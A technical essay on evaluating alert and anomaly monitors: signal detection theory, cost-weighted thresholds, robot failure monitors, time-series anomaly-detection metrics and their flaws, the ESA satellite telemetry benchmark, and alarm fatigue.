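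Few organisations have written down how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm, but every alert threshold implies a ratio. A company that accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% acts as if a miss were about 2,600 times as bad as a needless alert. At Guam, silencing the low-altitude warning would have been justified only if the crash was less bad than the roughly 16,000 nuisance alerts avoided, or less bad than 32,000 if the warning had an even chance of saving the aircraft. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but it's hard to believe that anyone who did this calculation would have silenced the warning across the whole area.

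The rule also assumes that the ten-thousandth needless alert does the same harm as the first. If responders start to ignore alerts, it does much more harm, because it turns later hits into misses.

### Three kinds of alert on two curves

Signal detection theory uses one curve for all harmless cases, but needless alerts can be either false or a nuisance, and changing the threshold affects the two differently. Of the 9,999 needless alerts in the example, 999 came from a logging fault that counted files twice. If a fault instead multiplied file sizes by a thousand, harmless sessions would score higher than any thief's, and no threshold could remove those alerts without first removing every alert about a thief. A legitimate backup may look exactly like a theft of the same size, in which case no threshold can separate them.

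The value of *d′* also depends on what counts as a signal. Suppose that 9,500 of the million sessions involved unusually large downloads. The monitor flagged 9,095 of them, along with 999 sessions that didn't. The same alerts give the monitor a *d′* of 4.8 as a detector of large downloads and 3.97 as a detector of harm.

Nuisance alerts about real hazards are harder to filter out. A conflict that the controller is already resolving can get the same score as one the controller has overlooked, so no threshold can separate them.

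### Hazards that come in degrees

Two aircraft that pass 4.9 nautical miles apart have broken the five-mile rule, and two that pass 5.1 miles apart have not. Standard theory puts the first pair in the column for hazards and the second in the column for harmless cases, although a controller would hardly see a difference. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed fuzzy signal detection theory for such cases. Each event gets a value *s* between 0 and 1 for how hazardous it was, and each response gets a value *r* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the monitor alerted. An event can then be partly a hit and partly a false alarm:

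| Outcome | Degree | With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | min(*s*, *r*) | 0.8 |
| Miss | max(*s* − *r*, 0) | 0 |
| False alarm | max(*r* − *s*, 0) | 0.1 |
| Correct rejection | min(1 − *s*, 1 − *r*) | 0.1 |

The four degrees always add up to 1. The fuzzy hit rate is the sum of the hits over all events divided by the sum of *s*, and the fuzzy false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − *s*. The usual formula then gives *d′* from these two rates. In the paper's sample data, the rates are 0.773 and 0.236, and *d′* is 1.47.

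For aircraft, the paper sets *s* at 1 for a collision, 0.90 at five miles, 0.50 at ten and almost zero at twenty. If a monitor with only an on-off alert goes off for a pair that passes at 5.8 miles, the alert is a complete false alarm under standard theory. Under the fuzzy version, it counts as 0.88 of a hit and 0.12 of a false alarm, which is closer to how a controller would judge it. Grading can also reveal faults that a yes-or-no count misses. The FAA's User Request Evaluation Tool gives en-route controllers red alerts for predicted separations under five miles and yellow ones for wider separations that still deserve attention. In the runway paper, Parasuraman and colleagues report that a fuzzy analysis of field data found several pairs that came within five miles with only a yellow alert.

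The analyst has to choose the curve for *s*, and another analyst might put ten miles at 0.2 instead of 0.5 and get a different *d′* from the same tracks. The fuzzy paper acknowledges that the choice is partly subjective but says a sharp cut-off can be just as arbitrary. That is fair, but a legal cut-off is the same for everyone who measures.

Fuzzy scoring also penalises monitors that can only switch an alert on or off. If *s* is 0.6, such a monitor scores best by alerting, but it still receives 0.4 of a false alarm. The paper therefore warns against comparing the fuzzy scores of on/off monitors with those of monitors that have graded alerts. Where the harm from errors is known, a simpler remedy is to count each hit or miss as a whole one and weight each miss by the harm it could have done.

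### The responder as a second detector

The person responding to a monitor's alert usually weighs it with other evidence before deciding, so the responder is also a detector with a sensitivity and a criterion. Sorkin and Woods analysed such human-monitor pairs in 1985. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of the result in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, the human and the monitor together may do better than the human alone only if the monitor's false-alarm rate is relatively low.

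Suppose that analysts act on 80% of the genuine alerts they open. At the company's present threshold, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 harmful sessions, and the analysts stop 76. A stricter threshold flags only 92, but if the shorter queues let analysts recognise 83% of the genuine alerts, they stop slightly more than 76. The monitor and analysts together can therefore stop more harmful sessions even when the monitor flags fewer, and a designer who tunes the monitor by itself will tend to set the threshold too low.

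Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments point the other way. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while they watched a small traffic display for conflicts, with the help of an imperfect alert. The researchers compared two thresholds:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many false alarms as misses | 78% | 29% | 1.3 | −0.12 |
| Four false alarms for every miss | 91% | 47% | 1.4 | −0.64 |

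The alerts were about equally sensitive, so they differed mainly in their criterion. Pilots complied less readily with the alert that had more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the cursor better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms.

More than half of the aircraft in these trials were real conflicts, though, and under the cost rule the threshold should be low when hazards are that common. Even with the lower threshold, 42 of the 58 alerts were correct, a precision of 72%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a monitor with a precision of 1%.

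### The system operating characteristic

An alert that comes too late to help still counts fully toward the hit rate. For alerts meant to trigger an avoiding action, such as a climb or an emergency stop, Kuchar replaced the ROC curve with the system operating characteristic (SOC), which plots the probability that an alert succeeds against the probability that it is unnecessary. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) derives these probabilities from models of the sensors, the vehicles and the human response.

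Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, call an alert unsuccessful if an incident follows it and unnecessary if no incident would have happened without it. An alert can be successful but unnecessary, as when a pilot climbs away from an aircraft that was about to level off anyway. It can also be both unnecessary and unsuccessful, as when a driver swerves to avoid an imaginary collision and hits another car.

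An analyst places a situation on the plot by running the model forward from the same moment many times, both without an alert and with an alert followed by the avoiding action. The probability that the alert is unnecessary is the share of no-alert runs that end safely, and the probability that it succeeds is the share of alert runs that end safely. When two aircraft on a collision course are still far apart, an alert would almost certainly succeed but is probably unnecessary, so the point is at the top right. The point moves left as the danger becomes clearer, and eventually drops because too little time remains to escape.

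This supplies the outcome that recordings of real traffic lack, and it counts a hit that comes too late as a failure. But the results are only as accurate as the models. If real pilots take eight seconds to react and the model assumes five, the success rates will be too high.

A monitor that watches continuously can also wait before deciding whether to alert. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an aircraft above will fail to level off and will cause a collision, that a collision costs as much as 1,000 needless alerts, and that an alert now would certainly prevent it. Measured in needless alerts, the expected cost is 10 for never alerting and 0.99 for alerting now, so a monitor that had to decide immediately should alert. But if the monitor will know in ten seconds whether the aircraft is levelling off, it can wait and alert only if needed. If an alert at that point would still prevent the collision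 99% of the time, waiting has an expected cost of only 0.1. If it would work only 80% of the time, waiting has an expected cost of 2, and the monitor should alert at once.

Winder and Kuchar built this reasoning into the alerting logic with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each decision takes later decisions into account. They tested it on simulated encounters in which an intruding aircraft might or might not level off. The new logic could match or beat the alternatives on incidents and unnecessary alerts. Kochenderfer (2010) applied a similar method to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, with a score that balances the penalty for alerting against the penalty for a collision. Engineers had written the existing TCAS logic by hand over many years, and nobody could still justify some of its rules. An explicit penalty can also be wrong, but a reviewer can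 find and dispute it.

### The PhysioNet score for arrhythmia alarms

A contest run by PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for research, put a price on errors in 2015. Entrants received alarms from intensive care for five life-threatening disturbances of the heart's rhythm, and their programs had to keep the true alarms and suppress the false ones. Clifford, Silva and colleagues, in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, report that 38 teams submitted 215 entries. The score was the share of alarms that a program judged correctly, with a fivefold penalty for suppressing a true one:

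$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{true kept} + \text{false suppressed}}{\text{true kept} + \text{false suppressed} + \text{false kept} + 5 \times \text{true suppressed}}$$

Take 200 true and 300 false alarms, and two invented programs:

| | True alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | Plain accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious program | 190 | 240 | 86% | 79.6% |
| Aggressive program | 180 | 270 | 90% | 77.6% |

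The aggressive program, which suppresses 20 real emergencies, has the higher plain accuracy, but the cautious one has the higher contest score. The best entries in the contest's two events scored 81.39 and 85.04, according to PhysioNet's *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015).

The fivefold penalty for suppressing a true alarm is weaker than it looks. Correcting one suppressed true alarm raises the score about 1 + 4*S* times as much as correcting one false alarm, where *S* is the program's current score as a fraction. This ratio is about 4.2 at a score of 0.81 and reaches 5 only for a perfect program. A contestant at 0.81 would maximize the score by suppressing any alarm with less than about a 19% chance of being real. Few hospitals would knowingly silence an alarm with a 15% chance of signaling a life-threatening arrhythmia. A weight of five is adequate for ranking entries,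 but a hospital would need a much higher one to choose a threshold for its wards.

### Break-even false-alarm rates for robots

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) assigned costs to the errors of monitors that watch robots. The robots are simulated arms that move objects on a table. AI models control them by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. When a monitor predicts that an attempt will fail, the robot stops, resets and starts again. The researchers asked whether this had a lower cost than never intervening.

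One analysis of a robot arm set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. Every failed attempt timed out after 220 steps. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while, caught 88% of failures. It caught them at step 133 on average, so each catch saved an average of 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm, which ended an attempt that would have succeeded, cost about 1.24 resets. One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 catches.

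The monitor breaks even at the false-alarm rate *f*\* where the savings equal the losses:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{h \times \text{saving per catch}}{\text{cost per false alarm}} = 0.159 \times \frac{0.879 \times 0.090}{1.24} \approx 1.0\%$$

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, 13.7%, and *h* is the share of failures caught. The exact limit on the false-alarm rate is 1.01%. The researchers had tuned the monitor for a rate of 5%, but on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor added 0.08 resets per completed task to the 0.30 needed without one. With a different AI model controlling the arm, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even for an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2.0–3.3%.

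Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged five monitors on several sets of attempts. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts based on five standard measures of detection and timing, but in none of the 15 based on whether they lowered costs compared with never intervening. Part of this discrepancy comes from a flaw like the one in the sepsis study, where longer hospital stays gave the model more chances. Because every failure lasted the full 220 steps, a "monitor" that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers scored the arm-movement monitor only on the early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

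They also tried choosing thresholds by cost instead of aiming for 5%. In five of eight configurations, the resulting threshold produced no alarms on new attempts. This is a valid result, because the cost rule is meant to prevent alarms when the evidence is too weak to justify their cost.

Changing the robot's response to the same alarms affected the result more. Instead of resetting, the robot could pause, release any object it was holding, pull back and continue. This cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the total cost was still not clearly lower than that of doing nothing. A monitor did reduce the total cost in some tests with a deliberately weakened robot, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed.

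The break-even rates are also low because the failures did little harm. A robot that timed out lost some time and needed a reset, which it would also have needed after an alarm. If each failure also did damage worth one more reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same formula would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the monitor with a rate of 7.25% would be worth using. All the tests were simulations and the researchers chose the costs, so the 1.01% figure applies only to this robot and these costs. Anyone with logs of failures, alarm times and costs can repeat the calculation for another monitor.

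## Counting alerts in continuous data

The simulated robots made separate attempts, and the company's computer system recorded separate sessions, so in both examples it was clear what counted as a case. A temperature sensor or a satellite produces an unbroken stream of measurements, so whoever scores the monitor has to decide what counts as one case. Different choices can make the same monitor look excellent or useless.

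### A week of pump readings

Suppose a monitor reads the temperature of a pump once a minute for 10,000 minutes, or about a week. The pump overheats once, for 500 minutes. The temperature hovers around the alarm threshold during that time, so the monitor raises ten alerts of five minutes each. It also raises two five-minute alerts while the pump is fine.

| Unit of counting | Hit rate | Precision |
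|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Events, with each alert counted separately | 1 of 1 (100%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Events, with the ten alerts merged into one detection | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Counting minutes penalises the monitor for 450 minutes of silence during the fault, although an engineer needs only one alert to go and check the pump. It also gives one 500-minute fault as much weight as a hundred five-minute faults. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, count events instead, arguing that short faults can matter more than long ones, which people are likely to spot anyway.

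When precision is calculated by counting events, a monitor that alerts continuously gets a perfect score, because its single alert detects every fault. Kotowski and colleagues correct for this by multiplying precision by the share of normal time without an alert. That share is zero for the continuous monitor, so its precision falls to zero. For the pump monitor, the share is 9,490 of 9,500 minutes, so its precision stays at about 33%.

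They score repeated alerts separately, dividing the number of detected events by the sum of detected events and redundant alerts. The pump monitor, with one detected event and nine redundant alerts, gets 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Spacecraft engineers told them that repeated alerts are nearly as annoying as false ones.

The false-alarm rate is the least stable figure, because the number of correct rejections in a quiet period depends on the unit of time the scorer chooses. The two needless alerts cover 10 of 9,500 normal minutes, a rate of 0.1%. If the unit is an hour, they fall in two of about 158 normal hours, a rate of 1.3%. If each alert had been a glitch in a single reading, measuring every second instead of every minute would have cut the rate by a factor of 60 without reducing the number of interruptions.

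Measuring alerts per hour avoids this problem because it doesn't require a count of correct rejections. The pump monitor raises 12 alerts in 167 hours, or 1.7 a day. The intensive-care study logged 2,942 alarms in 298 hours, or about ten an hour. Managers can use this rate to plan staffing if they know how much equipment it covers. If each of 1,000 pumps raises two needless alerts a week, the technician responsible for them gets about 12 an hour. But a monitor can have a low alert rate because it misses real problems, so the rate means little without a hit rate.

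### Point adjustment

Researchers call the search for unusual stretches in such data time-series anomaly detection. Their test data come with labels that mark where each anomaly starts and ends. A detector gives every time point an anomaly score and flags the points above a threshold. The usual measure of success is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{hit rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{hit rate}}$$

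F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If points were counted individually, the pump monitor's 10% hit rate would give it a low F1. In 2018 Xu and colleagues introduced a more lenient rule, point adjustment. If the detector flags any point in an anomaly, the scorer treats every point in that anomaly as flagged. The reasoning is sensible, because one alert is often enough for someone to act.

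A detector can also score well under this rule by chance. One that ignores the temperature and flags 2% of the same 10,000 readings at random will, on average, flag 10 of the 500 anomalous readings and 190 of the 9,500 normal ones.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 490 | 190 | 5% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Point-adjusted | 500 | 0 | 190 | 72% | 100% | 0.84 |

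The chance that at least one of the 500 anomalous points gets a flag is 1 − 0.98<sup>500</sup>, which is above 99.99%. The adjustment then counts all 500 points as hits, even if only one was flagged by chance, while each flag on a normal point still counts as one false alarm.

Flagging fewer points can raise the score further. A random detector that flags 0.1% of points hits the anomaly at least once in about 39% of runs, and in those runs its adjusted F1 is about 0.99. Reporting only one of those runs would make the detector look nearly perfect.

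The inflation depends on how long the anomalies last. If the 500 anomalous minutes were 50 separate ten-minute faults, a detector that flags 2% of points would have only an 18% chance of hitting each fault, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.23.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of these measures, describes an easy fix, which is to calculate precision before the adjustment. The random detector then has a precision of 5% and a hit rate of 100%, for an F1 of about 0.10. Another variant gives credit only if the detector flags one of the first few points of the anomaly. With a limit of ten points, the random detector would get credit for the 500-minute fault 18% of the time.

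### Random scores against published detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tested how much this mattered by comparing seven published detectors with random scores on five widely used datasets. The data came from two water-system testbeds (SWaT and WADI), two NASA missions (MSL and SMAP) and a set of server machines (SMD). Each method used the threshold that gave it the best result. The table shows the highest score among the seven detectors in each column.

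| Dataset | Adjusted F1, best detector | Adjusted F1, random | Ordinary F1, best detector | Ordinary F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| WADI | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| MSL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| SMAP | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| SMD | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. On MSL, they got 0.931, compared with 0.927 for the best detector. The exception was SMD, whose anomalies average only 90 points, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets. Without adjustment, the best detectors did much better than chance on SWaT, WADI and SMD but barely better on MSL. For years, papers had reported adjusted scores above 0.9 on data where the detectors may have found very little.

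Most of the detectors still did poorly without the adjustment. Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained neural network and a rule that uses the size of the measurements as the anomaly score. On SWaT, that rule had an ordinary F1 of 0.78, close to the 0.81 of the best detector, a graph-based network called GDN. Kim and colleagues write that only GDN beat these simple baselines on every dataset, but in their results it scored below them on MSL (0.217 against 0.239).

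Their remedy, PA%K, adjusts an anomaly only if the detector has flagged more than K% of its points. With K at 20, the random detector in the pump example has practically no chance of an adjustment, so its F1 stays at 0.03. The pump monitor that raised ten short alerts gets no adjustment either, because it flagged only 10% of the fault. Choosing K therefore requires a judgement about how much of an anomaly a useful monitor should cover. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging F1 over all values of K. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores.

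### Scores for timing and overlap

Other researchers replaced point adjustment with measures of when an alert comes or how well it overlaps the anomaly. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which Lavin and Ahmad published in 2015, puts a window around each labelled anomaly and counts only the first alert inside it. That alert adds the most to the score near the start of the window and the least near the end. Alerts outside the windows lower the score, as do windows without an alert. The windows open before the labelled moment, so an alert before the anomaly can score higher than one just after it starts.

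Spacecraft engineers disagreed with Numenta's preference for early alerts. They told Kotowski and colleagues that an alert before anything is visible looks like a false alarm, because nobody can confirm it, and that it makes operators trust the monitor less. The team surveyed engineers and drew a scoring curve that falls quickly for early alerts and slowly for moderately late ones. For an isolated 500-minute anomaly, an alert 100 minutes late scores 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for one 100 minutes early. The engineers' preference makes sense for a control centre that reviews telemetry in batches. Numenta's preference is better if an early alert leaves time to prevent a breakdown and someone can check it. Air traffic control has the same conflict between early false alerts and late hits.

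Range-based precision and recall, which Tatbul and colleagues proposed in 2018, score each anomaly by whether the detector found it, how much of it the alerts covered, which part they covered, and in how many pieces. The analyst sets the weights. Suppose the analyst multiplies the pump monitor's 10% coverage by one-tenth because it came in ten pieces. The hit rate is then 1% if only coverage counts, 51% if coverage and finding the fault have equal weight, and 100% if only finding it counts. This flexibility suits a company that knows what it needs, but scores from papers that use different weights can't be compared.

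Affiliation metrics (Huet et al., 2022) have no weights to set. They divide the timeline into one zone per anomaly, with borders halfway between neighbouring anomalies. Within each zone, precision depends on how close the flagged points are to the anomaly, and recall on how close the anomaly's points are to a flagged point. Both scores compare these distances with what random placement would give, so 0.5 means no better than chance.

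Flags can be close to anomalies by accident, though. If a detector scatters flags everywhere regardless of the data, every anomalous point is near one, so recall approaches 1 while precision stays around 0.5, giving an F1 of about 0.67. The original version of the metric also left zones without flags out of the average precision, so a detector that found one anomaly precisely and missed four could score higher than one that found all five fairly well. Kotowski and colleagues gave the empty zones a precision of 0.5 instead.

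Volume under the surface (VUS), from Paparrizos and colleagues in 2022, extends area-under-the-curve scores. It adds a buffer on both sides of each anomaly, where the label falls gradually from 1 to 0, so a flag that is slightly early or late still gets partial credit. It then calculates the area under the curve across all thresholds and repeats this for a range of buffer widths. VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve, and VUS-PR uses the curve of precision against hit rate.

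Nobody has to choose a threshold for VUS, which is convenient for comparing detectors but leaves out how many alerts a responder would receive. Kotowski and colleagues rejected it for spacecraft partly for this reason, since operators need a yes-or-no alert, and partly because it takes too long to compute on large datasets. A wider buffer also enlarges the area in which a random flag earns credit. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes to correct for this by measuring how far a score is above chance:

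$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average random score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{average random score}}$$

If random detectors average 0.60, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.50.

### Random detectors against the newer measures

Most of the evidence that these measures resist random guessing came from the people who proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, independently tested this on 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. Lyu generated up to 41 random or otherwise uninformed sets of scores for each series and measured how often they came within 90% of the best of six real detectors. The result depended on how many sets a cheat could try before reporting the best one.

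| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, with K at 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Random scores rarely looked good on any of these measures after a single attempt. With 41 attempts, they matched the point-adjusted F1 on about 76% of series, and affiliation F1, which was meant to improve on that measure, was easier to inflate.

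The two versions of VUS differ because of the base rate. When an anomaly is one short block in a long series, the area under the ROC curve for random scores averages about 0.5 but varies widely between runs, so the best of many runs can be high. Precision for random scores stays near the share of anomalous points (a median of 0.34% in this archive), even in the best of many runs.

Researchers often train a model from several random starting points and report the best result, which inflates a weak detector's score through the same kind of luck that helps a random detector. Lyu therefore recommends stating the number of attempts and preferring measures based on precision. But even VUS-PR, which is based on precision, failed to separate the best of 41 random attempts from real detectors on 25% of series in Numenta's data, where anomalies take up a median of 10% of the points. On the server data,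 the real detectors were much better than chance, so the measures in the table rarely failed in this way.

Which detector ranks best also depends on the choice of measure. In Lyu's test of six detectors, even the measures that were robust to random scores ranked different detectors first on 63% of series, though their overall rankings were mostly similar. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) illustrates one reason. Many measures give the same score to two sets of alerts that cover an anomaly equally well, even if one set comes later or in more pieces.

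VUS-PR has become the main measure of TSB-AD, a benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos published in 2024 to replace older collections whose labels were faulty. According to *LEAP* (2026), a paper on a new detector, the benchmark contains 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets. The official test lists have 350 series with one channel and 180 with several, and researchers tune their detectors on separate series, as *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes. TSB-AD still reports point-adjusted F1 among its nine measures but doesn't use it for the main ranking.

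Scores on TSB-AD look low beside the old ones above 0.9. In LEAP's summary of published results, the best detector averages a VUS-PR of 0.48 on series with several channels. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that 5.0% of the points in those series are anomalous, so random scores would get a VUS-PR of roughly 0.05. The best detector therefore does much better than chance, but VUS-PR doesn't measure how many needless alerts an engineer would have to read each day.

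### Rare nominal events in spacecraft telemetry

Most of these benchmarks have only two labels, anomalous and normal. The European Space Agency (ESA) benchmark, which Kotowski and colleagues built with spacecraft engineers, adds a third label, *rare nominal event*, for unusual changes in the telemetry that the engineers expected or planned, such as manoeuvres, calibrations or eclipses. An alert about a rare nominal event is a nuisance alert.

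The benchmark uses data from two missions, each with more than 700 million measurements. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events. Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events, so a detector that flags every unusual event will mostly produce nuisance alerts there.

The engineers agreed that a monitor may raise an alert the first time it encounters a given type of rare nominal event, but not after that. The benchmark's default scoring does not follow this rule, because none of the tested detectors could tell rare nominal events from anomalies. It counts a detected rare nominal event as a hit and an undetected one as a miss. A second set of results covers only anomalies and ignores alerts about rare nominal events. Neither version penalises a monitor for a nuisance alert about a planned manoeuvre.

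The main score is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than hit rate, because false alarms are costly to investigate and put operators off using the monitor. These are four detectors on a small set of Mission 2 channels:

| Detector | Precision, all events | Hit rate, all events | F0.5, all events | Hit rate, anomalies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed isolation forest | 95% | 94% | 0.95 | 0% |
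| Telemanom, pruned | 98% | 54% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 56% | 97% | 0.61 | 100% |
| Telemanom | 19% | 99% | 0.22 | 100% |

An isolation forest gives high scores to measurements that are easy to separate from the rest. The windowed version processes 17 consecutive readings at a time. Telemanom, which NASA engineers developed, forecasts each channel and flags measurements that depart from the forecast. Its pruned version ignores small departures.

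The windowed isolation forest ranks first by the default score, but all of its hits were rare nominal events and it found no anomalies. The two detectors that found every anomaly also raised so many needless alerts that their precision for anomalies alone was 0.4% and 0.1%. The test set had only four anomalies, so the hit rates of 0% and 100% are weak evidence of how these detectors would do on others. The evidence about nuisance alerts is much stronger because the test set had many rare nominal events.

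On Mission 1, by contrast, the default score understates the detector's performance. The pruned Telemanom detected about 28 of the 65 events in the small channel set, including 25 of the 29 anomalies. It therefore raised no alert for about 33 of the 36 rare nominal events, as an operator would want. The default scoring counts these as misses and gives the detector an F0.5 of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for anomalies alone.

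A better measure is the share of known rare nominal events that trigger an alert, which Kotowski and colleagues propose for future detectors that can learn from feedback. If first occurrences are counted, this share would be about 8% for the pruned Telemanom on Mission 1 and at least 94% for the windowed isolation forest on Mission 2. Reporting it beside the hit rate for anomalies would show the difference, which the default score does not.

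A public competition based on Mission 1 kept the default convention. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes the task as flagging any sufficiently atypical pattern. A detector could therefore rank high in the competition by detecting unusual telemetry, even if its alerts were not worth reading.

Detection is also easier on the small channel sets. On all the channels of Mission 1, no detector in the original study had a precision above 5%. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from networks trained on the labels, the best with a precision of 83% and a hit rate of 63%. But the networks' results probably refer to time points rather than events. The paper defines accuracy as the number of detected events divided by the sum of detected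 events, false alarms and misses, so accuracy can never exceed the precision or the hit rate. For the best network, this formula gives about 0.56, but the paper lists 0.98, which is possible only if correct rejections are counted too. On the same channels, the accuracies of the two untrained statistical methods are below both their precision and their hit rate, as a count of events requires. The two groups may therefore have been scored in different units, which makes the comparison between them unreliable.

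### What operators' commands explain

Some rare nominal events look exactly like anomalies in the measurements. For example, a reset is a rare nominal event if an engineer ordered it, but an anomaly if the spacecraft reset by itself. In four classes of events on Mission 1, the label given to similar changes in the same channels depends on whether there was a command. No detector can tell the two apart using only the measurements.

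The benchmark therefore includes the commands, but the small channel sets leave them out, so none of the four detectors in the table received them. On the full sets, Telemanom and one other network received 15 of the 821 kinds of command as inputs. Engineers had picked commands that might be useful, and the team kept those that occurred often enough to learn from. Even with these inputs, Telemanom's precision for all events on Mission 2 was only 5%. The network used the commands to improve its forecasts and had not been trained to recognise planned events.

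Silencing alerts after every command would not help. Mission 2 recorded 1.9 million command executions in three and a half years, or about one a minute, so practically every anomaly follows some command. The true rate was higher, because the team stretched the timeline to keep the missions anonymous. A monitor needs information about which commands affect which channels and what a normal response looks like, because a missing or unusual response is itself an anomaly. Engineers at a control centre could look up some of this by name, but the public data replace the names with numbers.

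Some rare nominal events aren't triggered by a command. The mission plan can account for some of these, such as eclipses and planned autonomous operations. The published event counts don't separate commanded events from the others, so they don't show how many nuisance alerts perfect knowledge of the commands would prevent. Past data won't always be enough either. One rare nominal event on Mission 1 followed a one-off execution of a command that the engineers had not marked as useful, so a detector would have had no earlier examples to learn from.

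## What needless alerts do to the people who receive them

The main score in the spacecraft benchmark favours precision, partly because false alarms discourage operators from using a monitor. If that is right, a needless alert not only takes someone time to check but also makes that person slower to act on the next genuine one.

People who receive many needless alerts become less responsive to them. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue, and psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming. In a case that the American press publicised in 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*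 (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014). But we can't tell from the nurses' memories whether they never noticed the alarms or dismissed them and later forgot.

### Four effects with one name

People use "alarm fatigue" for at least four different effects:

- *Habituation.* People notice a repeated sound less and less, as with a ticking clock. The effect depends on how often the sound occurs, so a genuine alarm that makes the same sound as the needless ones suffers equally.
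- *Discounting.* The responder hears the alarm, judges that it is probably needless, and finishes another task first. This depends on precision. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests from an AI agent may treat the next one in the same way.
- *Overload.* There are more alerts than anyone has time for. At five minutes each, the 10,094 alerts from the million sessions would take 841 hours to check, and they would take just as long if every one were genuine.
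- *Loss of trust.* The responder decides that the device is bad and stops believing its silences too, or stops believing other devices. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, describe experiments with up to eight automated aids in which errors by one quickly lowered people's trust in the rest, even though the rest were perfect.

Habituation, distrust and overload need different remedies. A new alarm sound might overcome habituation, but it gives people no reason to believe an alarm that is usually wrong. Extra staff can relieve overload without changing what people think of the alarms.

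These effects are easy to confuse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* includes a survey of 26 controllers at the West African control centre with the misaligned sensors. Nineteen said they analysed a conflict alert before acknowledging it, and the other seven inhibited the alerts. The researchers attribute this inhibition to the high frequency of alerts, but the centre had 315 in 11 months, or about one a day. Discounting is a better explanation, since only two of the 315 were true.

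Habituation is also incomplete. Ruskin and colleagues cite research in which irrelevant sounds disrupted attention and the disruption did not fade with repeated exposure. A nurse may therefore stop responding to a beep but still lose concentration every time it sounds.

### Compliance and reliance

A monitor affects people's behavior both when it raises an alert and when it doesn't. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to perform the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. For example, a driver complies with a collision warning by braking, and relies on the warning system by looking away from the road because it has given no warning.

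In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct. In the million-session example, 0.9% of alerts are genuine, but only one silence in about 198,000 is a missed harmful session. Someone who knew both figures would doubt the alerts and trust the silences. By this reasoning, false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should reduce reliance but not compliance.

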